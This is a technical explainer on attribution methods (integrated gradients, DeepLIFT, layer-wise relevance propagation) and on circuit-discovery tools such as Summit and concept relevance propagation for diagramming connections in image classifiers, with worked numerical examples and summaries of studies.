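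*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains why DeepLIFT and integrated gradients usually agree. DeepLIFT calculates the average gradient of each non-linear step in one go, whereas integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole network. DeepLIFT needs far less computation, and in the paper's experiments it was usually a good approximation of integrated gradients. The approximation failed in a language model that multiplies activations together. In such networks, DeepLIFT's shares may no longer add up to the difference in the output. The attention layers of a vision transformer also multiply activations, so the same warning should apply to them.

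### How the flat part of the path adds noise

In the two-parent example, the gradient is exactly zero once the child is flat, so the flat half of the path has no influence on the scores. Miglani and colleagues found that real networks behave differently. They computed integrated gradients for 2,500 ImageNet photographs on three convolutional networks, starting from a baseline of zero. In Inception-v3, the logit of the correct class had on average made 90% of its rise by $\alpha$ = 0.28, yet the rest of the path produced attributions about 2.5 times as large in overall magnitude as those from the path up to that point.

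This happens because the logit stays nearly constant there while the gradients for individual pixels remain well above or below zero. Positive and negative attributions cancel in the total but still appear in the picture. The total can therefore be correct even when the individual scores are mostly noise, which limits what the adding-up check can establish.

Miglani and colleagues suggest stopping the path once the output has made most of its rise, a variant they call Split IG. They tested it by blanking out the highest-ranked pixels first, then the lowest-ranked first, and measuring the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 with the shortened path and 0.249 with the full one, and the other two networks also improved. The shortened path's attributions also changed less under small perturbations of the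 image. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected that, in tests of this type, the output may fall simply because the network has never seen an image with pixels blanked out. The test still indicates which ranking matches the network's response to blanking, and the flat curves don't depend on the test.

### Relevance, and who gets the bias

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the score of a class and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require only that the total stays the same from layer to layer. They note that different algorithms can satisfy this requirement and give different results. The usual rule gives each parent a share of the child's relevance in proportion to its weighted activation:

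$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{b_j + \sum_{k} a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of child $j$, and $a_i w_{ij}$ is the activation of parent $i$ times its weight to that child. $b_j$ is the child's bias, which versions of LRP handle differently. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) treats it as an extra parent whose activation is always 1. This parent receives a share of the relevance, but the share isn't passed back any further because the parent has no inputs. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) leave the bias out of the denominator, so all the relevance is divided among the real parents. In an example for a linear classifier, Bach and colleagues split the bias equally among the inputs.

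The invented car unit from the beginning shows how much this matters. On the photograph of a car, the wheel detector contributed 1.0 and the window detector 1.2, the bias was −1.5 and the unit output 0.7. The methods divide the 0.7 as follows, with a baseline of zero where they need one:

| Method | Wheels | Windows | Left with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 1.0 | 1.2 | −1.5 |
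| LRP, bias as an extra parent | 1.0 | 1.2 | −1.5 |
| LRP, bias left out | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0 |
| LRP, bias split equally | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT or integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 0.7 and ranks windows first, but the ratio between the parents varies from 1.2 to 1.8. Leaving the bias out can also exaggerate small contributions. If the parents contributed 0.06 and 0.04 and the bias 9.9, the parents would receive 6 and 4 of a relevance of 10, although the unit would have been almost as active without them.

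Shrikumar and colleagues object to giving the bias a large score because it makes the other scores jump. Their example is a unit with one input and a bias of −10. When the input is 9.9, the unit outputs 0 and gradient times input gives a score of 0. When the input is 10.1, the unit outputs 0.1, but gradient times input gives the input a score of 10.1 and the bias −10. DeepLIFT gives the same input a score of 0.1. In a diagram, such a jump would make a parent go from absent to dominant between two nearly identical photographs.

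The standard LRP rule doesn't solve the flat-child problem either. In the two-parent example, the child starts with a relevance of 1. The middle unit is at 0, so its weighted activation is 0, and the child's bias takes all the relevance, leaving none for the parents. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, in a network with only ReLUs, the rule is equivalent to gradient times input, up to a small stabilising term. It doesn't use a baseline to avoid flat regions, although Sundararajan and colleagues describe LRP as doing so. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a study of attribution in simulated physical systems, also notes that its LRP scores resemble input times gradient and share that method's implicit reference of zero.

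Splitting the child's bias equally does give the parents relevance here, but only because the middle unit is the child's only input. The middle unit gets the full 1 and passes 0.5 to each parent. If the child had a second input with a weight of 0, that input would get half of the relevance even though it can't affect the child. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists among LRP's general weaknesses that, under certain rules, an input that makes no difference can still receive relevance.

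The stabilising term, usually written $\epsilon$, is needed because the denominator may be close to zero. Suppose two parents contribute 5 and −4.9 to a child with no bias and a relevance of 1. Their shares are 50 and −49. Adding an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 to the denominator halves them to 25 and −24.5, so half of the relevance is lost. Another rule from Bach and colleagues treats positive and negative contributions separately. With the settings Samek and colleagues used, it would give these parents 2 and −1. This rule is stable and preserves the total, but it hides how strong the inhibition is, since contributions of 5 and −0.01 would also give 2 and −1.

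*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that using different rules in different layers gives more faithful pictures than any single rule. That may be good advice for pixel heatmaps, but in a chain it makes a link's thickness depend partly on the rule chosen for its layer, so the diagram should label each layer with its rule.

Biases also make this kind of flatness possible when the baseline is zero. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every parent's activation doubles the child's, so the child can't level off as its parents grow together. Ancona and colleagues show that standard LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline give the same attributions in such a network.

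### What the baseline decides

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients explain a difference, so the answer changes with the starting point. In the two-parent example, both methods give the following results:

| Baseline $(p_1, p_2)$ | Child at the baseline | Score of $p_1$ | Score of $p_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network and the photograph are the same in every row. With the middle baseline, the second parent gets twice as much credit as the first because it differs more from its baseline value. With the last baseline, the child is already at its maximum, so there is no difference to attribute to the parents.

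Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they used an all-black image, matching the digits' background. For DNA sequences they used either the expected frequency of each letter or an average over several shuffled copies of the sequence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero for the class and contains no signal, such as a black image. A near-zero score is not enough, because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed perturbation can also score zero for "elephant". Using that photograph as the baseline would leave traces of it in the attributions.

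With a black baseline, both methods always give a black pixel in the photograph a score of zero, because they multiply by the difference between the input and the baseline. A black tyre could therefore activate a wheel detector and still be missing from the visualisation. A parent whose activation matches its baseline also gets a score of zero.

Averaging over several baselines makes the result less dependent on any one of them. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes DeepSHAP, which does this for DeepLIFT. If the baselines were (0, 0) and (1, 0) in equal numbers, each parent in the example would get 0.25. These scores add up to 0.5, the difference between the child's value and its average over the baselines. For a diagram of a photo classifier, a sample of ordinary photographs seems the more natural baseline, because it shows what distinguishes this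 image from a typical one. A black image may not set hidden units to zero, since their biases may keep them active, so a description of a "baseline of zero" should specify whether the pixels or the parents are at zero. The same choice comes up when an ablation needs a replacement value.

### Objections that no choice of baseline answers

Even with a well-chosen baseline, one score per parent can't always predict what happens when parents are removed. Ancona and colleagues define a property called *Sensitivity-n*, which a method has if the scores of any $n$ inputs add up to the change in the output when all of them are set to zero. They prove that none of the methods they compare can have this property for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly. In the two-parent example, removing either parent alone changes the child by 0, which requires scores of 0 and 0, but removing both changes it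 by 1, which requires scores that add up to 1. A score of 0.5 for each parent therefore doesn't predict the effect of removing just one. A diagram could add a bracket around the two parents to show that either is enough.

In their experiments, removing inputs one at a time was best at finding the few most important ones, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were better at predicting the effect of removing larger groups. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether an input counted for or against the class, so the colours of a signed heatmap are less reliable than people usually assume.

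A child that needs both parents causes the opposite difficulty. Suppose it outputs $\min(p_1, p_2)$, with $p_1 = 1$, $p_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole score to $p_1$, because only the smaller parent affects the output at any point on the path. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading. Their alternative to the Rescale rule, *RevealCancel*, calculates the effects of positive and negative contributions separately and assigns 0.5 to each parent. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function to compare integrated gradients with a method that switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, which also assigns 0.5 to each parent. They call $p_1$ the critical variable, but find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. The even split is the safer choice for a diagram of what a child is made of. If a car detector needs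 both wheels and windows, the diagram should show the wheel detector even when it is the more active of the two.

Sundararajan and colleagues in turn criticise DeepLIFT and LRP for giving different answers on networks that compute the same function. They compare

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \quad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

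The networks $f$ and $g$ have the same output for every input. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. This discrepancy is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how the pixels affect the label, regardless of the hidden layers. It matters less for a diagram of hidden units, which ought to differ when the hidden units differ.

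Integrated gradients also involves an arbitrary choice, the straight path. A path that raises $p_1$ to 1 before changing $p_2$ would give the two parents of the flat child scores of 1 and 0. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that other paths keep the method's main formal properties, except possibly equal treatment of interchangeable inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that only the straight path guarantees this last property. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness, and proposes other sets of conditions that do identify the method. These results show which assumptions lead to integrated gradients, but someone who doesn't share those assumptions has no reason to accept the scores.

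How often flat units matter depends on the network. Shrikumar and colleagues used each method to choose up to 20% of a digit's pixels to erase so that a classifier would mistake it for another digit. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, so they infer that saturation is uncommon on those digits. Gradient times input may therefore be enough for a small digit classifier, provided that its scores pass the adding-up check. Samek and colleagues found that LRP gave better heatmaps than gradients on three large photograph collections, but they compared it with the size of the gradient, not multiplied by the input. This doesn't establish that LRP copes better with saturation, and several of them had also developed LRP.

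### Ending the chain at a logit

Even if every hidden unit responds normally, softmax can saturate, so that a large change in a logit barely changes the probability. If two classes have logits of 10 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.99995. Lowering its logit to 5 removes half of the evidence, but the probability only falls to about 0.993. Lowering the logit by another 5, to 0, reduces the probability to 0.5.

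Suppose two parents each add 5 points to a class's logit. Removing either lowers the probability by less than 0.007, but removing both lowers it by almost 0.5, so the two-parent problem reappears at the top of the chain. Gradients shrink too. Miglani and colleagues show that softmax multiplies the gradient of the class's own logit by $p(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the class's probability. This factor is 0.25 when the logits are equal, about 0.0066 at a logit of 5 and about 0.000045 at a logit of 10. Removing either parent lowers the logit itself by 5, whether or not the other is present.

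Using a reference doesn't remove the problem. Shrikumar and colleagues describe an output that turns a single logit into a probability, with a reference probability of 0.5. One input of 50 or two inputs of 100 each take the output almost to 1, but the single input gets a score of 0.5 while the two larger ones get 0.25 each. Because stronger evidence can receive a lower score, scores from different photographs are hard to compare. They therefore recommend explaining the logit instead of the probability. LRP normally starts from the logit too, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). Printing the logits next to the probabilities in the diagram makes saturation easy to spot, because logits that differ greatly will have probabilities that all round to 1.

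A class's logit doesn't show how that class compares with the others. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a unit can add a lot to the "car" logit without making "car" more likely. Suppose a wheel detector adds 3 to the logit for "car", 3 to "truck" and 0 to "cat". In a chain that ends at the car logit, the detector looks like strong evidence for a car, although it doesn't help distinguish cars from trucks.

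The difference between two logits fixes this, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The wheel detector contributes 0 to the difference between "car" and "truck", and 3 to the difference between "car" and "cat". Shrikumar and colleagues propose subtracting the average contribution over all classes from the contribution to each class. The average here is 2, which leaves 1 for "car", 1 for "truck" and −2 for "cat".

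But a difference leaves out whatever the two classes share. A diagram of "car" against "truck" would contain no wheels, and a reader might conclude that the network doesn't use them to recognise cars. To show how the network builds up its evidence for a car, the chain should end at the car logit, ideally with each last-layer unit's contribution to the closest rival printed beside it. The chain should end at the difference when the aim is to show why the network preferred "car" to "truck" on a particular photograph.

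### Pixels brighter than the screen allows

The remaining kind of saturation happens outside the network, when a program displays the sum of several parents' pictures. Suppose a screen shows brightness from 0 to 1 and the weighted pictures of three parents have these values at three pixels:

| Pixel | Parent A | Parent B | Parent C | Sum | Clipped at 1 | Divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
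| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Clipping sets every value above 1 to 1. Parent A alone already exceeds this maximum, so the first two pixels look the same and parent B's contribution can't be seen. Dividing every value by the largest sum makes B visible again, but on a screen with levels from 0 to 255, C's pixel drops from about 26 to 5, which is hard to tell from black.

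An ordinary brightness scale also clips negative values to 0, which makes inhibition look like no connection. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses a scale from −1 to 1 for its heatmaps, with blue for evidence against a class and red for evidence in favour. This keeps the signs, but as with the grids of weights, readers can't compare strength between separately scaled pictures unless each shows its original maximum.

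The program can detect saturation by counting the pixels outside the displayable range before it draws the picture. If there are many, a square-root scale is a possible compromise. In the example it would put the three pixels at 1, 0.77 and 0.14, so all three parents would remain visible, but a pixel that looks half as bright would no longer represent half the value. It is usually clearer to print each parent's picture beside the sum, with its weight. Anyone who feeds a combined picture back into the network to test it should use the unclipped values, or at least measure the child's activation on both versions, because clipping changes the input.

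## Choosing which connections to draw for a given class

A diagram of one class has room for a few dozen connections, and the size of a weight is a poor guide to which ones to keep. Suppose one parent of a unit has a weight of 0.9 and a mean activation of 0.1 on photographs of the class. On average it adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the unit's sum. Another parent has a weight of 0.3 and a mean activation of 2.0, so it adds 0.6, almost seven times as much, yet ranking by weight would place it below the first. The weights are the same for every class but the activations differ, so the order of the two contributions might be reversed for another class.

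A diagram for a class needs connection scores based on photographs of that class. Several methods compute such scores, and they can give quite different graphs of the same network.

### Three scores for one link

The simplest score is weight times activation, $w_k a_k$, which is exactly what parent $k$ adds to the child's sum before the ReLU. Ablation measures the effect after the ReLU. If $h$ is the child's output and $a'_k$ is the value that replaces the parent's activation, the change is

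$$\Delta_k = h(a_k) - h(a'_k) \approx (a_k - a'_k)\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial a_k}$$

With a replacement value of zero, the right-hand side is gradient times activation. If the child stays above zero throughout, this product equals the true change and the gradient equals the weight, so all three scores agree. Otherwise they can differ. In the table, the parent has an activation of 2.0, and the "rest of the sum" is the bias plus the other parents' contributions.

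| Weight | Rest of the sum | Child's output | Weight × activation | Gradient × activation | Change under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |

In the last row, the parent is what keeps the child switched off. Ablation detects this and the gradient doesn't.

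Ablation needs a separate run of the network for every link, whereas gradients give approximate scores for all links at once. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses the gradient version on language models, sorts the links by absolute score and keeps the top $k$. According to the paper, the method can fail with some output measures. For example, the distance between the altered network's predictions and the original ones is at its minimum when nothing has been altered, so every gradient is zero there and every link gets the same score.

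The score also depends on the replacement value. Suppose the parent that averages 2.0 on the class also averages 1.9 on photographs in general. Replacing its activation with zero gives it a score of 0.6, but replacing it with the general average gives only 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If the parent with the weight of 0.9 averages 0.01 in general, using that average as the replacement gives it a score of 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so it ranks first again. Zero is the right replacement for finding what makes up the child's sum, and the general average is the right one for finding what sets this class apart. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the choice between zero, an average and the activation from another input can change which circuit a method recovers.

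All these scores measure a link's effect only on the child, which may itself be unimportant to the class. If a link adds 0.6 to a child, and each point of that child adds 0.1 to the class's logit, the link contributes 0.06 to the logit. A link that adds only 0.2 to a child contributes more (0.4) if each point of that child adds 2 to the logit. Of the four methods below, only concept relevance propagation includes the child's effect on the class in a link's score.

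### Summit

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) presents an interactive program that draws a graph for each of InceptionV1's 1,000 classes. Its inputs are the trained network and the 1.2 million labelled photographs in ImageNet, the dataset that defines those classes.

The program first measures each channel's importance to the class. For every photograph, it divides each channel's largest activation by the total for the layer. It then records channels, strongest first, as long as their shares total no more than 3%. If the top shares are 1.2%, 0.9%, 0.7% and 0.5%, it records the first three. A channel's importance to the class is the number of the class's photographs on which the program recorded it.

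The score of a link is weight times activation, adapted to grids. The program slides the grid from parent $k$ to child $c$ over the parent's map and takes the largest value at any position:

$$L_{k,c} = \max_{p,q}\sum_{i,j} W_{i,j,k,c}\;a_k(p+i,\,q+j)$$

For each photograph and each child, the program records the five parents with the highest scores. The strength of a link is the number of photographs in which the parent was among the child's top five. When a route passes through an intermediate layer inside an InceptionV1 module, the program uses the weaker of the two steps.

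The program then combines the two counts using a version of PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the nodes of a network by how often a random walk visits them. The walk follows strong links more often and restarts more often at important channels. In each layer, the program selects channels from the highest rank down until they account for 7.5% of the layer's total. The drawing has one row per layer, with a constructed image for each channel. Channels recorded on more photographs have larger images, and more frequent links have thicker lines. Pointing at a channel brings up ten image patches that strongly activate it. The team computed the graphs for all 1,000 classes in under 24 hours on a workstation with eight graphics processors.

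They evaluated it by exploring the graphs and ran no quantitative test. The best-known case is the tench, a yellow-brown fish. The early layers of its graph show detectors for fingers, hands and people, and the first fish detectors appear only in layer mixed4d. Most of the photographs labelled "tench" turned out to show a person holding the fish. Lionfish have venomous spines and people don't normally hold them, and their graph has no detectors for people.

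Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network uses its people detectors to represent the tench. The graph is good evidence that those detectors are active on tench photographs, as one would expect in any network that can detect hands, but not that they raise the tench logit. The score for a link also takes the maximum over positions without checking whether the child is active there. And because the program keeps only the largest values, a strongly inhibiting parent will rarely appear.

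Five channels caused a related problem because they were highly active for every class and so looked important for all of them. One responded to the frame of the image. The team removed all five and rebuilt the graphs. Measuring activations against the average over all classes would have made such channels look less important without anyone having to find them by hand.

### Concept relevance propagation

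*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) starts from a single photograph and a class. Its method extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which usually produces a single heatmap of the pixels in which the contributions of all units overlap. The user selects one or more channels in a layer, and the program sets the relevance of the others to zero before passing the rest back towards the pixels. For example, suppose a "dog" score of 10 is split into 4 points for a fur channel, 1 for an eye channel and 5 for the other channels. Keeping only the fur channel passes its 4 points back to the pixels and produces a heatmap of where fur counted towards "dog".

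The same calculation gives a score for each link. Let $d_{ij}(s,t)$ be what parent $i$ at position $s$ adds to child $j$ at position $t$, $z_j(t)$ the child's whole sum there, and $r_j(t)$ the child's relevance there. The link's score is

$$\text{score}(i,j) = \sum_{t} r_j(t)\,\frac{\sum_{s} d_{ij}(s,t)}{z_j(t)}$$

If two parents add 6 and 2 to the fur channel's sum at the only position that matters, the first receives 3 of the channel's 4 points and the second receives 1. A different parent that added far more to a channel irrelevant to "dog" would receive no points.

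The program ranks units by relevance and keeps the top few. One published graph explains a VGG-16 channel that the researchers labelled "animal on branch", using a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird. The graph goes back two layers and shows the two strongest parents at each step. Their labels include horizontal wood, a brown knobbly texture and colourful feathers. The width of each line shows the share of relevance flowing along it. Each channel appears beside photographs on which it was most relevant to the class, rather than most active, cropped to the relevant parts.

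Four channels that respond to buttons and keys show why the difference between activation and relevance matters. Their activation maps on a given photograph partly overlap. For "remote control", the two channels that respond most to round buttons have positive relevance and one that responds most to keyboard layouts has negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs are nearly reversed. The fourth channel has little relevance to either class but a lot to "typewriter keyboard". A graph based on activations could include all four channels for both classes, and so present evidence against a class as if it supported that class.

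A channel can be relevant to a class without being necessary for recognising it. In photographs of safes, Achtibat and colleagues found channels that responded to a watermark and were relevant to the label "safe". They set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero, one after another, and found that the watermark had helped the network recognise the safes but wasn't necessary.

The main human evaluation used two image classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants, 25 for each explanation method, had to judge from an explanation whether the border had influenced a prediction. With concept relevance propagation, they recognised 89.1% of the cases where the border mattered and 72.6% of those where it didn't. The corresponding figures were 74.9% and 52.6% for the next best method, Grad-CAM (a coarser kind of heatmap), and 53.7% and 49.7%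 for integrated gradients, which is about chance. Participants nevertheless rated the explanations from concept relevance propagation as the least clear. They saw heatmaps and example photographs, so the study supports those parts of the method but did not test the graph of parents and children.

### Cross-layer attribution

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, wanted a graph for a visual concept, given a few dozen photographs of it. They score a link between neighbouring layers by activation times gradient, averaged over the photographs:

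$$s_{m,n} = \text{mean}\left(|a_m|\,\frac{\partial \lVert h_n\rVert_2}{\partial a_m}\right)$$

Here $\lVert h_n\rVert_2$ is the norm of the child's map, which combines its activations at all positions into one number. A parent that is highly active but hardly affects the child gets a low score, and so does an influential parent that is inactive on these photographs.

The user fixes the number of units per layer, $k$. The program first selects the $k$ units in the first layer whose links to the next layer have the highest total. In each later layer, it selects the $k$ units whose links from the chosen units in the previous layer have the highest total. It then sweeps backwards and forwards through the layers, reselecting each layer's units based on those chosen in the neighbouring layers, until the selection stops changing.

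The result is stable but may not be the best available. Suppose $k$ is 1 and there are two layers. Parent P has links of 2, 4 and 3 to the children R, S and T, and parent Q has links of 7, 0 and 1. P has the higher total (9 against 8), so the program starts with P and selects S. On the way back, P is also the best parent of S, so the program stops with the link of 4 and misses the link of 7 between Q and R. Larger values of $k$ make this less likely.

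Rajaram and colleagues ran the method on 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, with five units in each of three layers of InceptionV1. The graph contained the car unit from the earlier sections and its parents for windows, wheels and car bodies, which Olah and colleagues had found by hand. It also contained other units that responded to cars. Thicker lines show higher scores, and each unit has photographs from the dataset beside it.

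For a harder test, they built a set of images in which the parts of each class were known. Each image contained two small photographs, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, on a plain background, and the pair defined the class. They made 20 of these classes from ten ordinary ones, with 3,000 training images per class. They retrained InceptionV1 on these images and used 25 images per part to look for the units associated with each part. Then they blocked the signal from the selected units in one layer to the selected units in the next, and left everything else at its original value.

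Blocking units selected by weight size had a negligible effect on accuracy, as did blocking random units. Blocking the most active units had a clear effect, and blocking those selected by cross-layer attribution had a much larger one. This is direct evidence against ranking by weight for a particular class, though the task was artificial. The errors also made sense, since with the sports car units blocked, the network was about equally likely to give an image of a sports car and a loafer any of the labels that contained "loafer".

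### Granular concept circuits

The other three methods produce one graph at a time for a class, a concept or a chosen unit. Kwon, Lee and Choi's *Granular Concept Circuits* splits the network's response to one photograph into many small graphs. The method starts from every unit whose activation on the photograph ranks in the top 1% over all photographs, and follows that unit's links towards the output.

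A link has to pass two tests. One is ablation. The program sets the source unit to zero, measures how much each unit in the next layer falls, turns any rise into zero and divides by the total. A statistical rule for extreme values then sets the threshold, so that only unusually strong links pass. The other test compares the photographs that activate the two units most:

$$S_{\text{flow}} = \frac{|S_{\text{source}}\cap S_{\text{target}}|}{|S_{\text{source}}|}$$

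If 12 of the source unit's top 50 photographs are also among the target's top 50, the score is 0.24. The link passes if its score is at least the average for all candidate units. The process then repeats from each accepted unit until no further link passes.

For a photograph of a scoreboard, ResNet-50 gave 17 graphs, including one for the sky, one for flags and one for a clock. Each graph is drawn as bands whose width shows the ablation score, with cropped photographs at the nodes.

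The researchers tested the graphs by setting all the units in them to zero for 100 photographs and measuring the average logit. In ResNet-50 it fell from 17.17 to 6.41, compared with 15.66 when they removed the same number of random units and 16.12 when they removed units from outside the graphs. The average fall over four convolutional networks was 8.6 points, ranging from 4.4 in MobileNetV3 to 11.3 in ResNet-101, compared with an average of 2.35 for random units. The researchers also removed or restored individual links in the last block of ResNet-50 in order of their scores. Cross-layer attribution gave slightly steeper curves, so it seems to rank the most important links a little better.

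In one study, 33 participants gave the graphs 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the photograph and 4.0 for covering its different concepts. More than 90% found the links appropriate. These are opinions about whether the graphs look sensible, whereas Borowski's participants had to predict what a unit would do.

The overlap test makes the graphs easier to read but may remove the links that explain how parts form a whole. If a wheel detector's top photographs were close-ups of bicycles and a car detector's were whole cars, the overlap would be near zero even if the car detector depended heavily on wheels. Links between units that detect nearly the same thing pass the test easily. One of the published ResNet-50 graphs follows channel 861 through four consecutive blocks. Each block of a residual network adds its input to its output, so some of these links may show little more than a channel being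 carried forward.

### One photograph or a whole class

A graph for one photograph is the natural choice for explaining a mistake. Kwon, Lee and Choi examined a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet-50 had labelled "soccer ball". The schipperke logit rose when they set the activations to zero in a graph of units related to soccer balls, and also when they doubled the activations in a graph of units related to the dog. A graph averaged over correctly labelled schipperkes would probably not have contained the soccer ball units.

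A single photograph can't show whether a link is typical of its class. The hands in the tench graph are meaningful because they recur across the whole class. If the graph were drawn from one photograph of an angler, they would look like a coincidence.

The method used to combine scores across photographs affects which links count as typical. Suppose one link scores 10 on ten of 100 photographs and 0 on the rest, while another scores 1 on all 100. Both have a mean of 1, so cross-layer attribution would rank them equally. If a score of 1 is enough to enter the top five, Summit would count the second link 100 times and the first only ten. Counting therefore favours common links, while a mean can rank a rare but strong link just as high.

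Counts and means don't show which links occur together. Suppose the network recognises 60 photographs of a class by route A and 40 by route B, and that the main link of each route scores 1 when in use and 0 otherwise. A link from some background feature scores 0.45 on every photograph. The means are then 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.45 for the background. A graph of the two links with the highest means shows A and the background but omits B, which the network uses for 40 photographs. A graph of all three wrongly suggests that the network uses A and B together.

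CLIP's "red traffic light" is a class of this kind. Rajaram and colleagues describe at least two routes to it, one from the appearance of the light and another from written words. They isolated the text route by running cross-layer attribution on unrelated photographs with the words printed over them. Removing the units they found in one layer raised accuracy on photographs of traffic lights with misleading labels from 3% to 87%. But this worked because they already suspected that the text route existed. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that sentences with different templates also activate distinct circuits in language models, so it analyses each template separately.

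If nobody knows the routes in advance, one can score the links for each photograph, sort the photographs into groups with similar scores, and draw one graph per group. Grouping gradients stops opposite cases from cancelling in the same way. Printing the number of photographs in each group next to its graph shows how common each route is.

### What the user has to decide

The first step is to choose the photographs, because they affect which connections seem important. Photographs of four kinds of car bring out units that respond to all four, whereas photographs of sports cars alone may bring out units that respond to red paint or racetracks. Some methods use only photographs that the network classifies correctly, which leaves out the connections behind its errors.

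The number of units per layer determines how crowded the graph is. With $k$ units in each of three layers, there can be up to $2k^2$ links, so going from five units to ten raises the maximum from 50 to 200. A fixed number also makes every layer look equally complex, which Rajaram and colleagues call the main limitation of their method. Summit lets the number vary. Its graph for "strawberry" has only a few large channels in layer mixed5a, while its graph for "drum" has many small ones. A fixed $k$ would leave out some of the channels for "drum" or add less important ones for "strawberry".

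A threshold can apply to individual scores or to their running total, counted from the strongest link down. Suppose one child has three parents that contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another has 20 parents that contribute 0.05 each, so both totals are 1. A threshold of 0.1 per link keeps all three of the first child's parents and none of the second's. A threshold of 80% of the running total keeps two parents for the first child and 16 for the second. This covers most of the contribution to each child, but 16 links may be too many to read. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses running totals of influence for Gemma-3, a model that takes both images and text, with cut-offs of 80% for nodes and 98% for links.

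The caption should state which rule the user applied. Printing how much of each child's total the drawn links cover would also help readers avoid mistaking a sparse part of the graph for a simple part of the network.

### Vision transformers in 2026

All four methods come from work on convolutional networks, although *Granular Concept Circuits* also applies its method to a vision transformer. In a vision transformer, *attention heads* move information between patches of the image, and blocks called MLPs process each patch separately. Each component adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which later components take as input. Any component can therefore be linked to any later one, not only to those in the next layer.

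*Seeing Through Circuits* draws these links for one class at a time. It uses 128 correctly labelled photographs and a second version of each in which a program has replaced the object with background. Taking the links one by one, the method replaces each link's signal with the one from the altered photograph, and drops the link if the class's lead in the logits hardly changes. For ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, fewer than 10% of the links were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the class.

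Gradient-based methods are faster than ablation, but the best one needed about ten times as many links to reach similar accuracy, and plain gradient scores did little better than removing links at random. The ablation method has to test every link at least once, which the researchers name as its main practical limitation.

Comparing each photograph with its painted-over version also removes links that carry only background information, because the background is the same in both. For the tench, the hands would probably remain in the altered photograph, so the graph would lack the links from hand detectors that Summit draws. The researchers intend this, because they want a graph of how the network recognises the object. Someone looking for accidental cues in the training data would want to keep those links.

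A bigger obstacle for a diagram is that the nodes are whole attention heads and MLP blocks. An MLP block contains thousands of units, which no single picture can represent. *Seeing Through Circuits* leaves combining its links with an analysis of individual units to future work. Chen and colleagues use the sparse features of a transcoder as nodes, and these can be labelled. Reading the links from the transcoder's weights avoids computing attributions over a whole dataset, but their ablations showed that raw weights are a weak guide to which features a class relies on.

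One method for vision transformers finds small sets of links with a demonstrated effect on a class, and another provides readable nodes. Neither yet shows links from the original network with a labelled part at each end, as the car diagram does.

### How much the graph changes with the photographs

If a graph describes a class, other photographs of the same class should give roughly the same graph. The usual measure of this similarity is the *Jaccard index*, the number of links or units that two graphs share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two graphs with 100 links each have an index of 0.6 if they share 75 links.

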